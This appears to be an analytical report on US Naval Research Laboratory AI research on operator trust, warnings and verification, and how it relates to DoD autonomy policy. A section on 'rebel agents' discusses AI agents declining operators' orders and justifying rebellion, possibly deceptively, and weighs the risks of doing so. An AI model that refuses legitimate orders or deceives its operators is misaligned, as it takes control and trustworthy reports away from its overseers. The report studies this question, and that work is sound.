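The first two came from an eye tracker. When the model predicted damage, the hazard flashed on the operator's screen, and she decided what to do. The designers had the system only warn the operator because more automation can make people complacent and less aware of the situation.

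These warnings halved the rate of damage to the drones compared with no warnings. This is a large practical gain, though it doesn't show how many warnings were false alarms. The model also worked well on variants of the original task.

Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (2013), tested whether the warnings had to be accurate. Each participant supervised five simulated drones on a map with 18 hazards, one of which jumped to a new place every four seconds. When a drone reached its target, the participant had to find an object, such as a ship or a car, in a photograph. The map stopped accepting commands during the search, but the other drones kept flying. The model recalculated the danger twice a second. It flashed the hazard that threatened a drone for one group, and a randomly chosen hazard at the same kind of moment for the other.

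Accurate warnings led to fewer errors, so at least part of the benefit came from directing attention to the right place, not just from a flash keeping people alert. The participants were undergraduates who had about ten minutes of instruction, some practice and two ten-minute sessions. The researchers analyzed data from 22 of the 29 participants and discarded the rest because of eye-tracking problems. A shipboard system that relies on eye tracking would need a fallback for such failures.

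The team also compared the model with a simpler system that gave a warning as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard. The simpler system's warnings came earlier and needed no eye tracker, but participants made more errors of memory and planning, in which they saw the warning, turned to something else and didn't come back in time. With the model's later warnings, they made more errors of perception, such as noticing the flash too late. The timing of a warning therefore affects which kind of error an operator is likely to make.

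Avoiding a circle on a map depends mostly on attention. An operator deciding whether a boat is hostile could look straight at it and still judge wrongly, and this model would not predict her mistake. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the model addresses one condition for exercising that judgment, that the person notices there is something to judge.

### Proving that the support system works

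Constance Heitmeyer of NRL's Center for High Assurance Computer Systems, a separate branch from NCARAI, led an effort to combine models of the operator with mathematical proofs about software. Her co-authors on *High assurance human-centric decision systems* (2013) included Aha, Trafton and Breslow. The paper defined human-centric systems as ones that need substantial human oversight and control, and used a system for controlling drones as its example. It said that how to develop high-assurance systems of this kind was "unknown".

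In *Building high assurance human-centric decision systems* (2015), Heitmeyer, Pickett, Leonard and colleagues begin the formal part of their method with scenarios. Developers draw Event Sequence Charts, which show the order of events in each scenario, and a Mode Diagram, which specifies the system's modes and how it moves between them. For the drone task, a chart might show the software predicting that the operator will miss a hazard, highlighting the hazard, and receiving a new route from the operator. The diagram might specify what must happen before the system leaves its warning mode.

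The team's method turns the charts and diagram into a single formal model of the system. Analysts can check this model against requirements, such as keeping a warning on the screen until the drone is out of danger, and find flaws before anyone has built the full system. Carolyn Gasarch of NRL built a prototype of the tool, and Michael Thomas of the University of Maryland applied it to ground vehicles.

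The researchers used the overload model to predict when an operator would need help, and built models of individual users from data on how study participants had behaved. In a pilot study, they used these artificial users in place of people to look for the best amount of automated help for each kind of user. This makes it easy to try many designs, but a design that suits the artificial users may not suit the people they imitate, particularly if those people change how they work once they have help.

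A proof about the formal model might establish that the software always issues a warning when the overload model predicts a miss, but not that the prediction is right or that the operator will respond. It also would not cover a situation the developers left out of their charts or a fault in the eye tracker. Engineers still need to test for these problems with the real equipment and trained operators.

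### Agents that decline orders

In the work described so far, the operator corrects the machine. *The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) argued that AI agents, like people, sometimes have good reason to object. Alexandra Coman was then at NRL and the National Research Council. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) develops the argument more fully. It defines rebel agents as ones that can oppose the goals or plans assigned to them, or the attitudes and behavior of other agents, and argues that refusal can serve ethics and safety and help an agent carry out its task correctly.

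Refusal is easiest to defend when the agent has information that the operator lacks. If she orders the survey vessel up a channel and its camera detects swimmers, she would probably rather it stop, report them and ask for a new order than obey. But the operator may have information that the agent lacks. If the swimmers are Navy divers waiting for the vessel, its refusal leaves them without support. The group also considered agents that refuse an order because it conflicts with their ethical rules or doesn't suit their abilities.

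One objection to agents that can refuse orders is that they may conflict with DoD's principle that AI be governable. The principle's wording requires that people be able to deactivate the AI, so an agent could satisfy it by always obeying an order to stop, even if it declined new tasks. In practice, new tasks and orders to stop are hard to separate, because an order to return to port assigns a new task and also ends the current one. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in front of a larger ship.

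One solution is to let the operator override any refusal by repeating the order. Refusal then works like a warning, which fits the principle well and would have dealt with both the swimmers and the divers. However, this does not protect against an operator who insists on a mistake, and it does not help when the vessel is out of contact. Independent judgment could matter most in cases like these, but people would also have the least chance to correct a bad refusal.

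Coman and Aha discuss the risks of rebel agents as well as the benefits. One ability they examine is "counternarrative intelligence", which an agent uses to justify its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively." Studying this ability is different from recommending that a military agent deceive its operator. If an agent did deceive its operator, the override would lose much of its value, because the operator would be relying on a false account when deciding whether to use it.

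The original inverse trust score also handles refusal poorly. It would count a declined command as a failure or an interruption, although the group expected that a well-founded refusal could increase an operator's trust. A robot that used the score to decide when to object would learn to comply even when it should object.

Aha and his colleagues then studied how rebel agents can explain their behavior and still perform their tasks well. *Key Publications*, a bibliography on disobedience in AI, lists papers of theirs up to 2019. Outside NRL, *Artificial intelligent disobedience*, a 2025 article in AI Magazine, proposed a scale of agency for AI teammates, described what disobedience might look like at each level, and outlined some initial boundaries for research on the subject.

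### Trust in both directions

An agent that declines an order is in effect deciding how far to rely on the person who gave it. *NRL Researchers Release “Putting AI in the Critical Loop” Book* (Pasquini, 2024) summarizes how *Putting AI in the Critical Loop*, a book that Elsevier published in February 2024, treats trust as mutual: people need to trust AI, and future AI may also need to trust people.

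The book grew out of a 2022 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and has contributors from around the world, so it isn't a statement of NCARAI's views. Donald Sofge, one of its NRL editors, leads NCARAI's section on distributed autonomous systems. Ranjeev Mittu, another NRL editor, heads a different branch, Information and Decision Sciences. The two had also edited a 2016 book on the subject, in which *Learning Trustworthy Behaviors Using an Inverse Trust Metric* (Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha, 2016) appeared.

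For a machine, trusting a person can mean just predicting whether she will do her part of a task. The overload model already makes this kind of prediction when it estimates that an operator will miss a hazard. Inverse trust instead estimates the operator's confidence in the robot, and this estimate could be high even when she is too tired to notice the robot's mistakes. A machine that tracked both estimates could treat her silence as approval only when she was likely to be paying attention.

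It is much less clear what a machine should do when its trust in the operator is low. It could show her a warning, ask her to confirm an order, call a second person or act without her. Acting without her would shift control to the machine when she was busiest, and a wrong prediction could take a decision away from someone who was handling the situation well. In the drone experiments, the software only made the hazard flash.

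## Does NCARAI's research supply what the policies ask for, and has it shaped them?

NCARAI has worked on most of what DoD's policies require of AI, but its results are mainly methods and small experiments. The table pairs each requirement in Directive 3000.09 or the AI Ethical Principles with the closest NCARAI research.

| Policy demand | Closest NCARAI work | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
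| Human judgment over the use of force | Warnings for drone operators who are about to miss a hazard | Whether operators who notice more also choose targets better |
| Interfaces that trained operators understand | Framework for testing explainable AI; displays of an agent's goal, reasons and expectations | Whether operators can predict a fielded system in combat |
| Traceability | Records of why an agent adopted or dropped a goal | Whether such records can cover a learned model's training data, or events the agent never detected |
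| Reliability within defined uses | Controllers that provably follow a specification; trials of an underwater vehicle | Whether the specification fits real conditions, and whether the agent picks good goals |
| Ability to disengage | Robots that change their behavior after interruptions; agents that may decline orders | Whether a person can always stop an agent, especially one out of contact |
| Equity | Little or none | Whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of people |

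NCARAI's research has a gap on equity because its agents mostly reason about routes, radar signals and fuel, where bias against groups of people hardly arises. Bias could arise if a vessel used camera images to distinguish fishermen from an armed crew, because a classifier trained on one region's boats might misclassify another region's fishermen as fighters.

### What the research could supply

Developers could use NCARAI's methods to produce their own evidence for a weapon's approval, but none of the research in the table would be enough to get a weapon approved. The directive requires realistic tests of the particular weapon, and NCARAI tested its agents mostly in simulation.

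NCARAI's measurements may be the most useful part of its research. DoD's research and AI offices have to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", but a phrase like "readily understandable" is hard to test. Studies in DARPA's explainable AI program measured how well users predicted what a system would do, so a requirement could be that trained operators predict an armed vessel's next maneuver in nine out of ten unfamiliar scenarios. A similar requirement for supervision, based on the overload experiments, could limit the share of hazards an operator misses while watching five vehicles.

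Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, which depend on how much risk commanders will accept. A good score would also leave part of the human judgment standard untested. An operator could correctly predict that the vessel will fire on a boat without realizing that the boat is a ferry.

### Evidence of influence

No known public document credits NCARAI with any part of Directive 3000.09 or the AI Ethical Principles. DoD set its human judgment standard in November 2012, more than a year before NCARAI's researchers published their work on inverse trust and the Goal Lifecycle, so those publications could not have influenced it. They could have influenced the 2020 principles and the directive's 2023 revision.

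The best evidence that NCARAI had a role is in research planning. In 2015 Alan Schultz of NRL, who has also directed NCARAI, co-led one area of DoD's Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated research on autonomy across the military. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) put DoD's autonomy research budget for that fiscal year at $149 million. Schultz's area covered how people and autonomous systems work together. Its first goal was calibrated trust, which the group linked to "agent transparency", meaning a person can understand what the agent is doing and why.

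So a senior NRL researcher helped set DoD's research goals on trust, but the group did not write weapons policy. The emphasis on trust may not have come from NRL. Schultz's co-leader was from the Air Force Research Laboratory, and the trust project that Bornstein described in most detail included evaluations of autonomy on Air Force aircraft.

Two years later, a Naval Research Advisory Committee panel studying autonomy at the request of the secretary of the Navy recommended "dramatically expanding" the community's work to create a research program on verifying autonomous systems. So the community's work reached the Navy's senior leaders. But the community's verification work was a separate area, led by officials from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and none of the panel's ten authors was listed as working for NRL.

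The policy document that most closely matches NCARAI's research is the *Science & Technology Strategy for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, which the Department of the Navy (2021) issued that July. Its design goal of "appropriate reliance" means calibrated trust, and its technical framework includes "goal and task negotiation" and "operational trust building". It also raises the question of whether a machine should trust a distant human whose information is partial, outdated or wrong, which is close to the problem Coman and Aha studied in agents that decline orders.

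A team from the Naval Research and Development Establishment developed the strategy. NRL belongs to this group of naval laboratories and engineering centers, so NCARAI's staff may well have contributed. But the strategy names neither NRL nor NCARAI, and the team could have taken the idea of appropriate reliance from human-factors researchers, who had been writing about it long before 2021.

In August 2025 DoD reorganized so that its AI office reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. That under secretary's office is also one of the sponsors of NCARAI's parent division, so it may now be easier for NCARAI's research to influence policy. Drafting records, or an acknowledgment from someone who wrote the rules, would be much better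 evidence of influence.

### The Navy's strategies of 2021 and 2026

The 2021 strategy treats trust as two problems. Individual trust concerns how and when a person should rely on a machine, and the Department of the Navy wanted users and developers to work on it together. Institutional trust concerns how the Navy should judge a machine, or a team of people and machines, and requires new ways to assure that operations are safe and predictable. NCARAI's inverse trust research falls under individual trust, and its work with Heitmeyer on formal models falls under institutional trust.

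The strategy also gives a reason to fund a laboratory like NCARAI. Nobody can predict which basic research will lead to the next breakthrough, so the Navy should support a broad range of it and tolerate failures. It should also avoid duplicating industry by investing where companies will not, for example in machines that must adapt during long missions in hostile waters.

The *Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which Acting Secretary Hung Cao released in July 2026, has a different emphasis. A team under the Navy's chief data and AI officer wrote the seven-page document, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. In the foreword, Cao called speed "the decisive variable in maintaining dominance", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Navy Strategy Outlines Roadmap to Weaponize Data, AI*.

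The new strategy is organized around a five-stage cycle in which the Navy collects data, moves it, controls access to it, analyzes it, and finally tests and uses the results. The main measure of success is "mean time to effect", the average time from capturing new data to a military response. The last stage includes both testing and delivering software updates and new automated functions to the fleet, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO*. Feedback from operations then starts the cycle again.

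This could improve testing, because real use reveals faults that a test range misses, but relying on it is a poor way to find a fault that kills someone the first time it appears. Mean time to effect measures how fast the Navy responds, not whether the response was right. However, the Navy's chief technology officer, Justin Fanelli, told GovCIO Media & Research that the service also judges investments by cost and operational effectiveness.

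The strategy adopts a "wartime footing" in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* takes "alignment" to mean that AI systems do what people intend, and traces the trade-off to DoD's wider AI strategy. The Navy passage also deals with organizational hurdles, so the word could refer partly to agreement between offices. Either way, the Navy would accept more uncertainty to move sooner.

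The strategy also calls for an AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, to choose priorities, direct resources and "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on sharing data and deploying AI. The Navy also wants to "push risk determinations to the lowest level". Approving changes before a war gives officials time to think that they may not have once fighting starts, but they would be approving them for systems and situations they have not yet seen. Neither the council nor local officers can waive Directive 3000.09, which binds all of DoD, including the Navy.

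The U.S. Navy's announcement of the 2026 strategy does not mention trust. It lists industry, academia, federal stakeholders and allies as partners, but not the Navy's own laboratories. The announcement is only a summary, however, and the two strategies had different purposes. The 2021 strategy, which the chief of naval research introduced, was about science and technology, while the 2026 strategy is about putting data and AI to use. The 2021 strategy also called for much faster adoption. Still, Fanelli wants people who can achieve "a significant win" in three months, and some of NRL's AI projects take 10 to 20 years.

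### Is slow review a danger or a safeguard?

Calls for speed predate the current administration. In 2017 the Naval Research Advisory Committee's panel summed up its advice as "Leverage autonomy faster or lose the next war." It criticized naval laboratories for trying to recreate Silicon Valley and told the Navy to buy technology instead of making it. It also objected to applying the same safety procedures to every system, and wanted lighter restrictions for cheaper ones.

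That makes sense if the main risk is losing the equipment, but price is a bad guide to the risk to people, since an inexpensive drone can still hit the wrong boat. The panel still valued testing. It wanted the Navy to build a "world-class" research program on verifying autonomous systems, partly so that the Navy could update them quickly.

DoD's January 2026 AI strategy pushes harder for speed by making the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for purchases, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy also lists testing and certification among the areas where DoD should remove "blockers". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, argued for haste in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that rules can be out of date within six months and that the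 United States has to respond to what its adversaries field.

Supporters of fewer limits also argue that people, not software, ensure lawful use. A DoD official told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." This is right about accountability, since a court-martial can't try a program. But testing is still necessary, because a commander can take meaningful responsibility for a weapon only if she knows roughly what it will do, and much of that knowledge comes from tests. The official also said that a human is always in the loop, which is more than the 2023 directive requires.

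Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth on June 12, 2026, a week after Trump ordered an update to the directive. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried revision would compress testing or weaken human judgment, leading to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, so an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing one. He asked for answers by June 26 on whether DoD had assessed this threat and which safeguards would remain.

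Gallego's concern is hypothetical because no updated directive is public. His point about enemy manipulation is still hard to dismiss, because a testing failure that an enemy can exploit is a military weakness, which should concern advocates of speed too. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability, but thought Congress should put human judgment over the use of force into law. The Senate's defense bill, as it stood that June, would have required human judgment in planning attacks but did not define it.

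DoD has meanwhile cut the staff who check reliability. Starting in May 2025, Hegseth reduced the operational testing office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active programs on one of DoD's fast-track routes for new weapons. The office's director is the official who can order new tests when an autonomous weapon's software changes, so the directive's safeguards could weaken even if its text stays the same.

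### What GAO found

In its October 2026 report, GAO argued that DoD must develop AI responsibly so that troops can "quickly and confidently adopt it." DoD made the same argument in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, which was meant to overcome hesitation as well as prevent harm.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office running the program had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026. At that time, DoD counted 378 uses of AI across the department. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the military services and agencies are supposed to settle shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

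Because of the lapse, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials struggled to learn from other parts of DoD while setting up their own oversight. The council still had no charter. GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's roles and how often it meets, and deal with the staffing shortage. DoD agreed with both recommendations.

GAO also asked ten DoD organizations about one AI project each. Four answered that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Those four projects therefore had no formal requirement that better research on trust or explanation could have helped meet. Ten projects are too few to represent 378, and a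 missing requirement doesn't prove that a system is unsafe.

GAO's claim that responsible use speeds adoption is plausible but not well established. The Decoder reported that DoD's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. The Responsible AI program was short of staff during that time, so people apparently adopt some AI without waiting for assurance. Much of that use is routine office work, though, and a ship's crew has more to lose from a wrong answer. In CIMSEC's *Future Tech*, a collection of articles on naval technology, John Babick asks whether sailors will trust onboard AI enough to use it, "but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves". A program aimed only at adoption could get sailors to use AI without keeping them from relying on it too much.

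### Do the methods work for large learned models?

The Navy's 2026 strategy calls for warships to carry large language models and AI agents that can work when an enemy jams communications. NCARAI designed goal reasoning for much the same situation, but it works very differently from those systems.

NCARAI's agents store their goals, plans and expectations as separate items, whereas a large language model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, with no separate entry for its current goal. The model can write down a goal and reasons for an action, and software can save them, but these may not match what produced the action. Such a record would be useful evidence, though weaker than the records NCARAI's planning agents can keep.

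Formal proof is harder still. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's panel called deep-learning components effectively "black boxes" and warned that many established verification methods, such as those for aircraft software, did not apply to autonomous systems. Bornstein had pointed out in 2015 that an autonomous system can face too many possible decisions for testers to examine them all.

One way around this is to prove properties of the software around the model. In NCARAI's design for teams of vehicles, a language model could in principle replace the goal-reasoning program that assigns tasks, and the proven controllers would still send an aircraft home when fuel ran low. This works for limits that a simple sensor can check, such as fuel, position or time. Guaranteeing that the aircraft never attacks a hospital ship would be much harder, because the controller would probably need another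 learned model to recognize one.

Methods that don't depend on the machine's internal workings should transfer more easily to language models. The inverse trust score requires only the outcomes of commands, and the overload model relies mainly on the operator's eye movements. NRL's framework for comparing a system with and without its explanations would also suit a language model, and may be even more valuable there because a fluent explanation can persuade an operator even if it is inaccurate. Searching for trustworthy behavior would be harder, because a language model can change its behavior in ways that nobody has listed, whereas NCARAI's simulated robot could vary only its speed and its clearance from obstacles.

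Frequent updates are also a problem because operators learn when to rely on a system partly by seeing where it fails, and a new model may fail in different places. Suppose the survey vessel's old software worked poorly in fog, and its replacement works well in fog but misses small wooden boats. An operator who had learned to take over in fog would now be on guard at the wrong times. If new models arrive within 30 days of release, crews may not have time for a full study before each change. They could instead rerun a fixed set of scenarios after every update, which would be quicker but would catch only the kinds of failure the scenarios' designers anticipated.
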